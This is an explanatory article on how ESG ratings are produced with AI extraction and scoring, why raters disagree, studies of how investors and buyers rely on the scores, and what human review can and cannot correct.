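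The typical error at this step is matching an article to the wrong company. If a factory fire injures workers at another company with a similar name, the software may attach the article to the gasket maker. It may also attach an article about a scandal at a subsidiary that the gasket maker sold two years ago. Neither source gives an error rate for matching, so it is hard to know how common these errors are.

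More material doesn't necessarily make a score more accurate, because much of it comes from the company being rated. Cai and colleagues point out that sustainability reporting is voluntary in most countries and that companies often treat it as public relations. A system that reads the gasket maker's entire website will mostly find information the company wanted to publicise.

### Extracting the figures

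Suppose the gasket maker emitted 2,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases this year. A language model has to find that figure in a long PDF.

| In the sustainability report | In the rater's database | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "2.0" in a column headed "thousand tonnes" | 2 tonnes | Wrong unit |
| 2,000 tonnes this year, 2,400 last year | 2,400 tonnes | Wrong year |
| A target of 1,500 tonnes by 2030 | 1,500 tonnes | Target recorded as a result |
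| No injury rate anywhere | 1.2 injuries per 100 workers | Invented figure |

The wrong unit would make the gasket maker look a thousand times cleaner than it is. The other errors look more plausible, so a reviewer who sees only the database is less likely to notice them.

How often models make such errors depends heavily on the task. *EulerESG* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5, on filling in standard tables of industry-specific metrics from company reports. The models' entries exactly matched manual extraction for 91–95% of metrics. That figure also counts cases where the model correctly recorded whether a company had disclosed something, so it doesn't only measure how accurately models read numbers. The test covered only 12 pairings of a company and an industry.

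If a rater extracts 40 figures per company with 95% accuracy, the average company has two wrong figures. If the errors were independent, only about 13% of companies would have none (0.95 to the power of 40). In practice, errors cluster. In *EulerESG*, all the models were almost perfect on Procter & Gamble and Macquarie, and the remaining errors were concentrated in more varied material such as BMW's. A rater could therefore get most companies right and a few badly wrong.

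Models did much worse when they had to answer questions in prose. *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested seven open models on ESG questions, giving them passages from a search system. They scored between 0.39 and 0.45 for factual correctness, where 1 is perfect. The paper attributes the low scores to the need for exact numbers, the many facts that depend on local rules, and the mixing of past results with future targets. This is a reason to be wary of a chatbot's summary of a sustainability report, even if a similar model can fill in a table well. However, the two tests used different models and marking methods, so the gap doesn't show that open models are half as accurate.

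Emissions are a particular weak point. Companies sort them into three groups: Scope 1 is what they emit themselves, Scope 2 comes from the energy they buy, and Scope 3 comes from everything else in their supply chain and from the use of their products. *ESGBench* (2025) found that a simple question-answering system struggled with these figures and with tables generally. The system was only a baseline, and software had generated the test questions, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

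Better design can prevent some of the errors. *Scope3Trace* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) limits the language model to finding the right pages and rebuilding the tables. Fixed rules then extract the numbers, convert the units and check each value against the original text, and the system stores the supporting passage beside the value. With the model's role this narrow, the choice of model made little difference. Three model families scored within 0.02 of each other on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong values.

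Zheng and colleagues also let several AI agents discuss the values freely, and the agents repeatedly replaced correct values with wrong ones, so adding more AI checkers doesn't always help. Checking values against the report's text should catch an invented injury rate, because the number isn't in the report. But if the AI gives last year's emissions instead of this year's, that number is in the report, one column to the left, so catching the error requires checking the column heading too.

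### Filling the gaps

If the gasket maker doesn't publish a figure, the rater has to leave the topic out, treat the gap as bad performance or estimate the figure. Jalet cites research that found many environmental and social variables in ESG datasets almost empty, with the gaps filled by default values or statistical guesses. In their own analysis, Berg and colleagues entered a zero when a rater had no data on a topic for a company, which amounts to assuming that companies that disclose nothing perform poorly.

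Data on Scope 3 emissions has the largest gaps, because a company needs data from its suppliers, who need data from theirs. A common substitute is to multiply the company's spending by an industry's average emissions per dollar. If the gasket maker spends $2 million a year on rubber and the rubber industry averages 0.5 kg of emissions per dollar, the estimate is 1,000 tonnes. If the company switches to a supplier with half the emissions at the same price, the estimate doesn't change. If the cleaner rubber costs 10% more, the estimate rises to 1,100 tonnes, although the true emissions have nearly halved.

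An industry average can also come from the wrong country. A study described by Stanford University (2026) found that estimates based on American data alone can miss the emissions in energy-intensive goods from China and Russia. AI can also cause the wrong industry's average to be used. Zheng and colleagues describe systems in which a language model reads a company's reports, infers its industry and applies that industry's average. If the model classes the gasket maker as a software firm because its website is mostly about design tools, the estimate may be far too low even if every later calculation is correct.

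Few companies have anything better than estimates of their Scope 3 emissions. In September 2026, EcoVadis and the consultancy Kearney published their Carbon Action Report on more than 56,000 companies that EcoVadis had assessed (EcoVadis, 2026). Wright (2026), in *Unreliable supplier data may cause companies to underestimate supply chain emissions*, reports that only 4% of these companies calculated Scope 3 emissions from primary data, meaning figures from their own suppliers. Most of the others used industry averages or didn't report Scope 3.

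The 4% is a share of all assessed companies, including those that made no calculation. Supply & Demand Chain Executive, citing another EcoVadis publication, states that 73% of rated companies do not report upstream Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers. If the same is true of the 56,000 companies, about 15% of those that do report would be using primary data (4 ÷ 27). That is still low, but it suggests that much of the problem is that companies make no calculation, rather than a poor one.

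The gaps matter because supplier emissions are so large. Tincello's *AI Eases Climate Reporting, but Human Oversight Remains* cites the Carbon Action Report's finding that upstream emissions averaged 27 times a company's operational emissions. The report also warns that companies with unreliable data may be underestimating their Scope 3 emissions by up to three times. In that worst case, which is not the typical error, a company with the average ratio would report nine tonnes of supplier emissions for each tonne of its own and miss another 18. Reading the company's own emissions more accurately could not make up for that. EcoVadis sells supplier ratings and carbon data, so it has an interest in showing that other data are poor.

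Suppliers' answers are often unverified too. EcoVadis' *80% of Tier 1 Suppliers Have No Process for Managing Sustainability Risks* reports that 42% of companies rely on unverified questionnaires and only 20% carry out on-site audits. MHL News' *Tier 1 Suppliers Not Managing Their Sustainability Risks* reports that 68% of corporate buyers use AI tools in sustainable purchasing, and 62% of those list checking carbon data among their top uses. But 30% of suppliers provide no carbon data to check. Software can flag a figure that is unusual for the industry, but a false figure close to the average will probably pass.

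AI may help more by collecting measurements than by replacing them. Tincello describes a pilot at the data-storage manufacturer Western Digital in which an AI agent handled emails with suppliers. The company says the pilot tripled the share of measured data from its biggest suppliers and cut collection time from about six months to four weeks. The pilot had no comparison group.

An estimate becomes more misleading when the database stores it in the same column as measurements. The purchasing manager sees "1,000 tonnes" for the gasket maker and "940 tonnes" for a competitor, and concludes that the competitor is slightly cleaner. If the competitor measured its emissions and the gasket maker's figure is an industry average, she can learn very little from the comparison.

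### Scoring each topic

The rater then turns facts into scores, such as a mark out of ten for labour practices. It could base that mark on staff turnover or, in an example from Berg and colleagues, on the number of labour-related court cases against the company. Both measures are reasonable, but they can give opposite results.

Raters also have to decide how much credit to give companies for promises. Cai and colleagues report that MSCI, one of the largest raters, uses 150 metrics for policies and 20 for performance, plus more than 100 for governance. These counts don't show how much each metric matters, but they do show that much of the available information is about what companies intend to do. A language model can easily find an anti-pollution policy in a PDF, but the PDF usually doesn't include information on whether the factory follows it.

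Kokubu (2026), in *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring*, tested whether models agree when they assign such scores. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek read the same 20 to 30 passages for each of ten Japanese firms and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The table shows two measures of agreement, averaged over pairs of models. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. Rank correlation measures how similarly the models rank the firms.

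| Criterion | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear emissions targets | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Tracking of progress | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Use of outside standards | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The models agreed best on whether a firm cited outside standards, which requires little more than spotting names. They agreed less on whether targets were clear or progress tracking was adequate. The low kappas overstate the disagreement, because most firms scored close to 5 and kappa tends to be low when scores vary little. The OpenAI model gave the same score as each of the others 64% of the time, and differed by two points in only 2% of comparisons. DeepSeek's model scored firms about 0.4 points higher on average, so a company that switched to it could see its suppliers' scores rise even if the suppliers hadn't changed.

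Kokubu suggests sending a firm to human review when the models disagree strongly about it. That would catch ambiguous disclosures, but not errors that all the models share. The models all read the same extracts from the firms' own reports and, as Kokubu notes, could not check whether the claims were true. Toyota's perfect average of 5 means that its reports clearly described targets, tracking and standards, not that its emissions are low.

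The study had no human scores for comparison, so it can't show whether the scores were right. Kokubu cites earlier work in which models matched expert coding to a meaningful but imperfect degree. Each model ran only once, so the study also can't show whether a model would give the same firm the same score twice. There is little direct evidence on repeated ESG scoring, and the closest is from the Ohio procurement study, in which repeated scores varied most on open-ended criteria such as innovation. Scores on ESG criteria that call for judgement may vary in the same way.

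### Weights and the final grade

Most of the final step is simple arithmetic. For a company with scores s₁, s₂ and so on, and a weight for each topic:

grade = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + w₃·s₃ + …

Berg and colleagues estimated each rater's weights from its published grades. A weighted sum of category scores explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in those grades, and more complex models, such as neural networks, did no better. The weights differed a good deal between raters. At KLD, an American rater that MSCI bought in 2010, the categories with the most weight were climate risk management, product safety and executive pay. At Moody's ESG they were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

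A rater doesn't need AI to calculate a weighted sum and is better off not using it. A buyer who pastes a sustainability report into a chatbot and asks for an overall ESG grade can't inspect the weights behind the grade, and those weights may change with the next version of the model.

Errors can also reach users before an analyst sees them. Cai and colleagues explain that MSCI recalculates its full ratings only at formal reviews, but that a change to a single data point can automatically alter the related scores, often within a week, without an analyst immediately reassessing them. This keeps the scores current, but it also means that a mistake, such as a figure in the wrong unit, can spread quickly.

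### Why raters disagree

Berg and colleagues compared the six raters' grades for 924 companies. The correlation between two raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that their grades rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no such relationship. Credit ratings, which predict default, have a correlation of 0.99 between agencies. The ESG raters disagreed most on governance, where the average correlation was 0.30, and least on the environment, where it was 0.53. Some companies in the top tenth for one rater were below average for others.

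The researchers then divided the disagreement into three sources:

| Source | What differs | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How raters measure the same topic | 56% |
| Scope | Which topics they include | 38% |
| Weight | How much each topic counts | 6% |

Most of the disagreement among the six raters would have remained even if they had all used the same weights. Arguments about ESG scores often concern weights, such as whether carbon should count for more than working conditions.

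Some measurement differences are hard to defend as differences of opinion. Anyone can look up whether a company's chair is also its chief executive, yet two raters' scores for this had a correlation of only 0.59. For membership of the UN Global Compact, a public list of companies, the correlation was 0.92. Differences in dates or definitions may explain part of the disagreement, but some of the scores were probably wrong.

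Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a company that scored well with a rater on one topic tended to score well with that rater on the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in topic scores after they accounted for the company and the topic. An analyst who admires a company may score it generously on every topic. A language model that reads a glossy report and scores every topic at once might do the same, though Kokubu's study didn't test for this.

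The 56%, 38% and 6% shares depend on how broadly the researchers defined their categories. "Supply chain", for example, combined 21 indicators from one rater with three from another, so some of the disagreement they attributed to measurement could equally be attributed to scope. If they had treated only identical indicators as the same topic, they would have found no overlap, and scope would have explained all the disagreement. But the results were similar when they used categories from an independent standards body, and when they used 2017 data without KLD. Raters have changed their methods since then, so the exact shares may no longer hold.

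Later work has treated the disagreement between raters partly as noise around a real signal. In *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, Berg, Koelbel and colleagues (2022) used each rater's scores to correct for noise in the others'. In simulations, this worked better than averaging the scores. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against forcing all raters to use one standard, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

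### Two raters with the same facts

Suppose two raters have the same correct facts about the gasket maker and a larger rival, and consider only emissions and labour practices.

| | Gasket maker | Rival | Better company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | 2,000 tonnes | 6,000 tonnes | Gasket maker |
| Emissions per $1 million of sales | 100 tonnes | 60 tonnes | Rival |
| Staff turnover | 10% | 20% | Gasket maker |
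| Labour court cases | 3 | 0 | Rival |

One rater uses total emissions and staff turnover, and ranks the gasket maker higher. The other uses emissions per sale and court cases, and ranks the rival higher. Changing the weights can't make the rankings agree, because the company each rater ranks higher scores better on both of that rater's measures.

Now suppose both raters use total emissions and court cases, and agree on the scores. The gasket maker gets 8 out of 10 for emissions and 4 for labour, and the rival gets 5 and 8. If one rater puts 70% of the weight on emissions and 30% on labour, the gasket maker scores higher overall, by 6.8 to 5.9. If the other rater reverses those weights, the rival scores higher, by 7.1 to 5.2.

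Real companies can also rank differently depending on the rater. In grades from June 2022 listed by Jalet, Refinitiv rated Exxon Mobil slightly above Tesla, at 66 to 63. MSCI gave Tesla an A and Exxon a lower BBB, and Sustainalytics also put Tesla ahead, with a lower risk score of 28.6 against Exxon's 36.5. An organisation whose purchasing or investment policy required "the better-rated company" would have chosen differently depending on which rater it subscribed to.

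### Is the fact right, is the indicator good, and are the weights defensible?

When the manager doubts the gasket maker's grade, she could be doubting a fact, an indicator or a weight, and each doubt needs a different kind of answer.

A reviewer can check an extracted fact by opening the sustainability report and seeing whether it gives emissions of 2,000 tonnes or 2,400. This shows only whether the database matches the report. The company may have measured its emissions badly or lied about them, and finding that out could take meter readings or a site visit. Still, there is a true figure, and everyone should accept it once somebody has established it.

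It is harder to judge whether an indicator is a good measure. Evidence can help, for example by showing whether companies with low staff turnover also have fewer injuries and less unpaid overtime. But people first have to agree on what "good labour practices" means, and an indicator that works for factories may be useless for banks. Most of the disagreement that Berg and colleagues measured comes from the choice of indicators or topics, so much of it would remain even if AI extracted the data perfectly.

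The weights in an ESG score are a matter of convention, so a pension fund worried about carbon taxes and a retailer worried about forced labour can each defend their own choice of weights. Both can reasonably demand that the rater publish its weights and apply them consistently.

Over-reliance can therefore come only from a wrong fact. If the manager accepts a grade that weights emissions more heavily than she would, she has instead adopted someone else's priorities, perhaps without knowing it. A department with its own priorities would do better to set its weights before anyone looks at a supplier, because buyers who override grades one at a time will probably weight the same topics differently for different suppliers.

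## How far investors and buyers rely on ESG scores

When a fund buys a company's shares just after the company's ESG score rises, the fund may be following the score, or the fund and the rater may both have noticed that the company has improved. To tell these apart, researchers look for cases where a score changed but the company did not. Raters have created several such cases by changing their methods.

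### When a lower number became better

Sustainalytics, a large rater, used to score companies from 0 to 100 on how well they managed ESG risks compared with others in their industry, with higher scores being better. In September 2018 it launched a new score for the risk that a company leaves unmanaged, which investors could compare across industries. This scale also ran from 0 to 100, but lower scores were better. Morningstar and Yahoo Finance, where anyone can look up the scores, showed the old version until October 2019 and then switched to the new one.

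Microsoft and Shell both scored 75 on the old scale. On the new one, Microsoft scored 13.8 (low risk) and Shell scored 34 (high risk). The numerical score fell for 94% of companies.

Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, used the switch as a natural experiment. They studied about 2,300 American companies, some of whose numbers had fallen much further than others. They compared abnormal returns, the part of a share's return that its usual relationship to the market does not explain, in the three months before and after the switch. Among companies in the same industry and month, those whose numbers fell by one standard deviation more had abnormal returns about 1.08 percentage points lower per month.

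Some of those falls might have reflected a worse view of the company, so the researchers repeated the analysis for companies whose number fell but whose rank among all companies did not get worse, about half of the sample. One of these, the furniture maker Herman Miller, had the largest fall of any company even though its rank improved from third to first. The results for this group were much the same, so investors seem to have reacted to the flipped scale.

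The quarter of companies with the largest falls had kept pace with the others before the switch. By November their monthly returns had dropped 2.5 points more than the others', and by the end of February 2020 the gap was no longer statistically significant. This shows that the shares stopped lagging, but it doesn't show that they made up the earlier shortfall. However, Schulich School of Business' *New Schulich Study Finds Blind Reliance on ESG Ratings Can Lead to Stock Mispricing*, a 2026 statement on the study's publication in *Management Science*, says prices eventually returned to their fundamental values.

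Rzeźnik and colleagues then looked at who had traded. For private investors, they used the trading app Robinhood's data on how many users held each share. They also looked at short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less.

| | Companies with the largest falls in the number | Companies whose number rose |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood users holding the share | About 10% fewer | About 10% more |
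| Shares sold short | About 4% fewer | About 10% more |
| Holdings of large institutions | No clear change | No clear change |
| Holdings of mutual funds | No clear change | No clear change |

Private investors followed the new scores, and short sellers took the opposite positions. Institutions that subscribed to Sustainalytics could see the scores a year earlier, so they had less reason to be confused. In a later abstract, Rzeźnik and colleagues go further than the 2022 text and state that institutions also traded against private investors.

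Flipping the scale tended to lower scores most for companies that had scored best on the old one, so anything else that turned investors against well-rated companies that autumn could be mistaken for an effect of the flip. This is less likely because there was no earlier gap. The effect was also weaker for companies with a public MSCI rating, which investors could use as a second opinion.

Sustainalytics and Morningstar had explained the change in advance, in writing and on video, but many private investors evidently missed it. A company could make the same mistake if its purchasing system automatically rejected suppliers scoring below 50, because it would have started rejecting the safest ones when the scale was reversed. Buyers could be confused even without a change, since they may see a Dun & Bradstreet grade, where 9 is the worst, beside an ESG score where 100 is the best.

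### An earlier change of method

In 2010, MSCI changed how it collected and interpreted data for its KLD ratings, which raised some companies' ratings and lowered others' although their conduct had not changed. Ariadna Dumitrescu, Albane Tarnaud and Mohammed Zakriya report in *How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that companies with an upgrade gained about 26% more individual shareholders, while institutions showed no significant response.

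The size of the effect is uncertain, because another summary of the same research, Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets*, puts the increase at 16.9%. Both summaries report that private investors bought after upgrades but did not sell after downgrades. Those on Robinhood, however, bought after upgrades and sold after downgrades.

The increase occurred mainly in large, well-known companies, whereas the Sustainalytics switch had a weaker effect on the share prices of the largest companies. These results need not conflict, because institutions own most of a well-known company's shares, so it may attract thousands of small shareholders after an upgrade without much effect on its price.

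### How ESG funds respond when a percentile rises

Professionals may see through a flipped scale more easily than a gradual change in whom a company is compared with. Refinitiv, another large rater, scores each company against others in its industry:

score = (companies with a worse value + half of those with the same value) ÷ all companies with a value

Refinitiv scores a company on a measure by counting the companies in its industry that do worse, adding half the number with the same value (including the company itself), and dividing by the total number of companies. Suppose a gasket maker is one of ten companies in its industry, and it beats three of the others and ties with none. Its score is 3.5 ÷ 10, or 0.35, which Refinitiv calls "satisfactory". If Refinitiv adds ten smaller companies and eight of them do worse, the score rises to 11.5 ÷ 20, or 0.575, which counts as "good", even though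 the gasket maker has done nothing differently.

Something like this happened from 2015, when Refinitiv began adding about 2,000 smaller American companies. Choi, Ferri and Macciocchi (2023) found in *Do Investors Fixate on ESG Ratings?* that the ratings of companies Refinitiv already covered rose by about 19 points on average. Two other raters' scores for the same companies showed no such jump. The researchers also found no improvement in the companies' toxic releases, greenhouse gas emissions or record of violations.

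ESG funds nevertheless became more likely than other funds to hold these companies. The funds did not buy more shares in companies they already held, which suggests that the score helped a company meet a threshold for inclusion but had no further effect. In the 2023 working paper, most of the effect came from funds that track an index. The later published version, *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?*, also found the effect among active funds, whose managers choose the shares themselves.

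This is better evidence of professional reliance than a link between scores and holdings. It also qualifies the finding that institutions ignore changes of method, because the small group of funds with an ESG label may react even if institutions as a whole hardly do. *Institutional Investors and ESG Preferences* also fits the idea of a threshold. It found that, in American holdings from 2010 to 2019, institutions tended to add companies with high scores to their portfolios but did not take larger stakes in them.

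Some funds appear to follow MSCI's ratings in particular. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2023) compared five raters and found that only MSCI's ratings helped to explain what American ESG funds held. On average, these funds' combined stake in a company was 13.1% smaller two years after an MSCI downgrade and 17.1% larger two years after an upgrade.

Those percentages apply to very small stakes. ESG funds owned about 0.063% of the average company, so a typical downgrade would cut that to about 0.055%. Yet share prices fell by 2.37% relative to expectations in the year after a downgrade, which is hard to attribute to such small sales alone. Other investors may have followed the rating, or the downgrades may have contained real bad news. Unlike the Refinitiv study, this one cannot separate these explanations, because MSCI often changes a rating when it thinks the company has changed.

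### What private investors say they use

Few private investors report using ESG ratings. Janssen and Zhang (2025), in *Do Retail Investors Care About ESG Ratings?*, surveyed 2,025 Germans who had invested in shares or funds. About 45% had never heard of ESG ratings, and only 6.1% actively used them when investing. Even so, 68% said they owned a sustainable share fund. Owners were much more likely than non-owners to say that sustainable investing made them feel good, but only 29% of owners found the ratings credible.

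In an experiment within the survey, each participant divided an imaginary €1,000 between a conventional fund and a sustainable one nine times. The screen showed each fund's percentile rank among all funds from two raters, MSCI and Refinitiv. The conventional fund was always at the 50th percentile with both raters. The sustainable fund was at the 25th, 50th or 75th with each, in every combination.

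The sustainable fund attracted about €8 more for each percentile increase in its average rank, and about €1.10 less for each percentile of disagreement between the raters. On these estimates, the fund would gain €200 if both ranks rose from 50 to 75. It would lose about €55 if one rose to 75 and the other fell to 25, even though the average would be unchanged. The effect of disagreement was slightly smaller when Janssen and Zhang allowed equal steps in rank to have unequal effects.

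It made sense for participants to be cautious when raters disagreed, because conflicting ratings are less reliable than matching ones. Disagreement mattered more to people who were less committed to sustainable investing and to those who knew more about finance. But no real money was at stake, and almost nothing except the ratings changed from one choice to the next. The experiment shows how people respond to ratings they notice, but it doesn't measure how often they notice them.

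Few people in the German survey use ratings, but private investors could still have moved share prices in 2019, as they apparently did. The survey and the American trading data cover different people, and a minority can move a price if they all trade in the same direction. Some people may also react to a number on a finance website without knowing that it is an ESG rating. The format of the information probably matters, because Moss, Naughton and Wang (2024) found that Robinhood users responded to news about earnings but not to companies' own press releases about ESG.

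### Suppliers, loans and executive pay

The best evidence on supplier selection also comes from Refinitiv's expansion. Choi and colleagues summarise 2021 research by Darendeli and others that compared newly covered suppliers with those Refinitiv already rated. Newly covered suppliers with low scores lost contracts and corporate customers. This suggests that buyers act on ESG scores, or on the information behind them.

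It does not show that the buyers were wrong, because some of these suppliers had never had an outside ESG rating, and a low score may have given customers accurate information that they could not easily have found elsewhere. A buyer who sees a first score might learn something new about the company, whereas an investor who reacts to a mechanical rise in an old score does not.

Hong (2025), in *The Dark Side of ESG Information*, found that the newly covered companies also cut their investment, and attributed this to lower expected cash flows rather than a higher cost of capital. Lost customers could be one reason for the lower cash flows.

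Vendors' surveys are weaker evidence of reliance. In one that MHL News reported, most corporate buyers said they use AI tools in sustainable purchasing, but a buyer can use a tool without letting it affect a contract. To show that scores affect contracts, a study would have to compare similar suppliers with different scores, or the same supplier before and after its score changed.

The evidence that lenders rely on ESG scores is even weaker. Esade states that companies with higher scores tend to pay less for debt, but this is only a correlation. Well-run companies may have both better scores and safer finances, so a lender could have set the same interest rate without looking at the score.

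There seems to be no comparable test of whether outside ESG scores change executive pay. If a board tied a bonus to a percentile score like Refinitiv's, its managers could earn the bonus just because the rater had added weaker companies to the comparison.

### When following a rating makes sense

Investors who sold Microsoft because its score had dropped to 13.8 misread a score that was correct on the new scale, rather than over-relying on a wrong one. The case of the ESG funds is harder to judge, because a company's higher percentile was correct as a comparison with more companies but was no evidence that the company had become more sustainable.

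Checking every rating may cost a fund more than it is worth. For example, a fund that manages $100 million, charges 0.2% a year and holds 500 companies would collect $200,000 a year, or $400 per company, to cover all its work. The published Refinitiv study found that among active funds, the effect was stronger for those with fewer assets, more holdings and lower expense ratios. One would expect this if managers followed the score because they lacked the resources to check it.

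Other managers have little choice but to follow the ratings. A fund that tracks an ESG index has to buy the stocks that enter it, and an active fund may have promised its clients a minimum rating. In the MSCI study, funds took up to two years to adjust after a rating changed. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* interprets this as compliance with such mandates, because a manager who saw the change as news about the company would presumably have traded sooner. Spaans, Derwall and Koedijk (2026), in *Mutual Funds' Discretionary Trades on Stock ESG Information*, similarly found that ESG funds traded on ratings more than conventional funds did and appeared less flexible.

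An investor may also follow a rating she thinks is meaningless because she expects others to. Anyone who understood the Sustainalytics switch could still have avoided a loss by selling before the people who misunderstood it. Darolles, Faverjon and Lambert (2026), in *Can US equity funds time ESG score updates?*, tested a related strategy. MSCI publishes new raw data on companies throughout the year but updates its final scores annually, so the researchers used the raw data to predict the updates. Trading on the predictions earned an abnormal return of 0.13% a month, or about 1.6% a year. Some of that return may have come from the raw data being useful news.

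A choice that makes sense for a fund manager may still disappoint the client. Someone who chooses an ESG fund to own cleaner companies gets no benefit when a company enters the fund with a higher percentile but the same emissions. Choi and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates funds, warned in 2021 that over-reliance on outside ESG ratings was a sign of inadequate checking. Their results support that concern but do not show how many funds would have chosen differently after a proper check.

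### Whether it matters that AI made the score

All these studies concern ESG ratings in general. The changes in rating method took place between 2010 and 2019, before generative AI was in wide use, and the German participants saw the names of two established raters. None compared a score that people believed came from AI with one they believed came from an analyst.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people rely on an ESG score more or less when told that AI produced it. The Greek teachers made smaller corrections to an overly harsh mark when they thought AI had given it, but they were marking schoolwork with a checklist of correct answers, so the result may not apply to ESG scores. Buyers might defer more to an AI-made supplier grade because it looks objective, or less because they doubt that software can judge working conditions.

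A large purchasing department could test whether buyers treat a grade differently when they think AI produced it. It would give its buyers the same supplier files and grades, and randomly tell them that either an analyst or an AI system had produced each grade. The test would need to include some grades that were too harsh and some that were too generous, each based on a known factual error, because the label may affect how buyers treat one kind but not the other.

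## What human checking can and cannot correct in ESG scores

Investors and buyers often act on an ESG score without checking it. The errors a reviewer can correct depend on what she compares the score with and whether she questions a fact, an indicator or a weight.

### What each check can settle

| Check | What the reviewer may know that the model does not | Can anyone verify the result? |
|---|---|---|
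| Tracing a figure to its page | Often nothing; she just reads the page again | Yes, against the report |
| Testing units and totals | What is plausible for a firm like this | The arithmetic, yes; an odd figure is only a warning |
| Confirming a controversy | Who owns the factory and how the dispute ended | Usually the event, but not how much it should count |
| Questioning an estimate | What the supplier buys and how it works | Only with a measurement |
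| Visiting a site | Conditions that no document records | Yes, for what is visible that day |
| Debating the weights | Her organisation's priorities | No |

Page references let reviewers quickly trace an AI answer to its source. *ESGLens* (2026) describes a system for analysing ESG reports in which the AI model must give a page number with the information it extracts. For *ESG-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions about such reports, two annotators separately checked each AI answer and its cited page, and labelled the answer correct, hallucinated or incomplete. "Correct" meant that the report fully supported the answer, so an answer that accurately repeated a false claim from the report would still be labelled correct.

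Reviewers cannot trace every figure behind ESG scores. *Assessing corporate sustainability with large language models* (Forster, Keil and colleagues, 2026) extracted 2.9 million observations from the reports of 600 European firms. At one minute each, checking them all would take one person about 30 years of full-time work. Testing units and totals takes less time, and software can run many of the tests. A reviewer can divide emissions by sales, compare emissions with last year's, or check that the sites' emissions add up to the company's total. If emissions have fallen by 99.9%, somebody has probably misread a unit, though the company may have closed a factory.

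A buyer who knows a supplier well can often see at once that a news story is about another firm with a similar name, and court records or a company register can usually confirm it. But she can only check what somebody has reported. Under its published rating method, EcoVadis (2026) awards suppliers points for an absence of negative news, which it treats as evidence that their management works well. EcoVadis acknowledges that coverage depends on press freedom and on how much public scrutiny a company gets. An obscure supplier may therefore earn those points because no journalist has looked at it.

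Estimates are harder to check because there may be no original figure to compare them with. Othman and Spence (2026), in *Adding fuel to the misinformed flames*, argue that managers who use AI to assess climate risk in a supply chain respond to a computed picture of environmental conditions because they can't observe them directly. A purchasing manager may know that the gasket maker has switched to recycled rubber, which makes the industry average a poor guide. She can then tell which way the estimate is probably wrong, but not by how much. Typing in her own guess would only replace one estimate with another, so she would do better to ask the supplier for measurements and label the figure as an estimate until they arrive.

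EcoVadis avoids this problem by using no estimates in its rating and giving lower scores when evidence is missing. It acknowledges that a firm may act responsibly but score lower because it has written nothing down.

A site visit can produce the most new information, but raters seldom make one. EcoVadis pays for independent site audits only in exceptional cases. It chooses suppliers that look risky, based on signs such as a headquarters in a high-risk country, no outside audit reports and a preliminary score of at least 55 out of 100. This is a sensible way to look for scores that are too high, but it won't find many that are too low or show how often scores are wrong overall. Site visits are also too short to measure a year's emissions, though an auditor can see problems such as a blocked fire exit.

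Visiting a supplier cannot establish how much weight each factor in its score should have. In each theme, such as the environment, EcoVadis bases 20% of the score on policies and 40% on actions. It also subtracts six points if a company has its headquarters in a high-risk country and adds three if it operates only in low-risk countries, so two suppliers of the same size with equally good paperwork can score nine points apart. Evidence about working conditions in different countries could inform the choice of these adjustments, but a reviewer can verify only that EcoVadis applied them consistently.

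### One supplier with three problems

Suppose the gasket maker's sustainability report covers its main factory, which emitted 2,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases. The AI got the unit wrong and recorded 2 tonnes. The company's second factory also emitted 2,000 tonnes but does not appear in the report. The purchasing department also cares more about labour practices than the rater does.

In this invented example, the emissions score starts at 9.5 out of 10 and falls by 0.75 for every 1,000 tonnes emitted. The labour score is 4. The rater gives emissions 70% of the weight and labour 30%, and the department accepts suppliers with a grade of 6 or more.

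| After each change | Emissions recorded | Emissions score | Grade | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2 tonnes | 9.5 | 7.85 | Accept |
| Unit corrected | 2,000 tonnes | 8.0 | 6.80 | Accept |
| Second factory added | 4,000 tonnes | 6.5 | 5.75 | Reject |
| Weights reversed | 4,000 tonnes | 6.5 | 4.75 | Reject |

The manager should easily catch the wrong unit, since 2 tonnes is less than a typical American car emits in a year. Correcting it changes the figure a thousandfold but not the decision, and she may then feel that she has done her review.

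The missing factory does change the decision, but the reviewer can't find it by rereading the report, because its figures agree with each other. She might find it by noticing a second address on a delivery note, or by comparing the sites in the sustainability report with those in the company's accounts. EcoVadis credits a company's emissions reporting only if it covers at least 95% of the operations under assessment, but an analyst can't apply that rule to a factory she doesn't know exists.

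An AI system could score perfectly on a typical test and still miss half of this supplier's emissions. Zheng and colleagues point out that tests of extraction systems focus more on whether the AI reads the document correctly than on how the figures relate to the company's actual assets.

If a company has two factories with equal emissions but reports only one, adding the second to its report will double its reported emissions even though its actual emissions haven't changed. LMU Munich's *Sustainability reports* describes a similar effect across large European companies, whose reported indirect emissions rose mainly because they counted more categories. A reviewer who compares two years therefore has to check what each figure covers before concluding that a company's emissions have risen.

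The disputed weight is not an error. Without the second factory, reversing the weights would have cut the grade from 6.80 to 5.20, and the department would have rejected the supplier because of its own priorities. Recording that change as a correction would make the score look less accurate than it was.

### When the reviewer and the model read the same report

A reviewer's agreement with an AI-generated ESG score does little to confirm it if the reviewer and the model both used the company's own report. It shows mainly that the reviewer's reading of the report matched the model's output.

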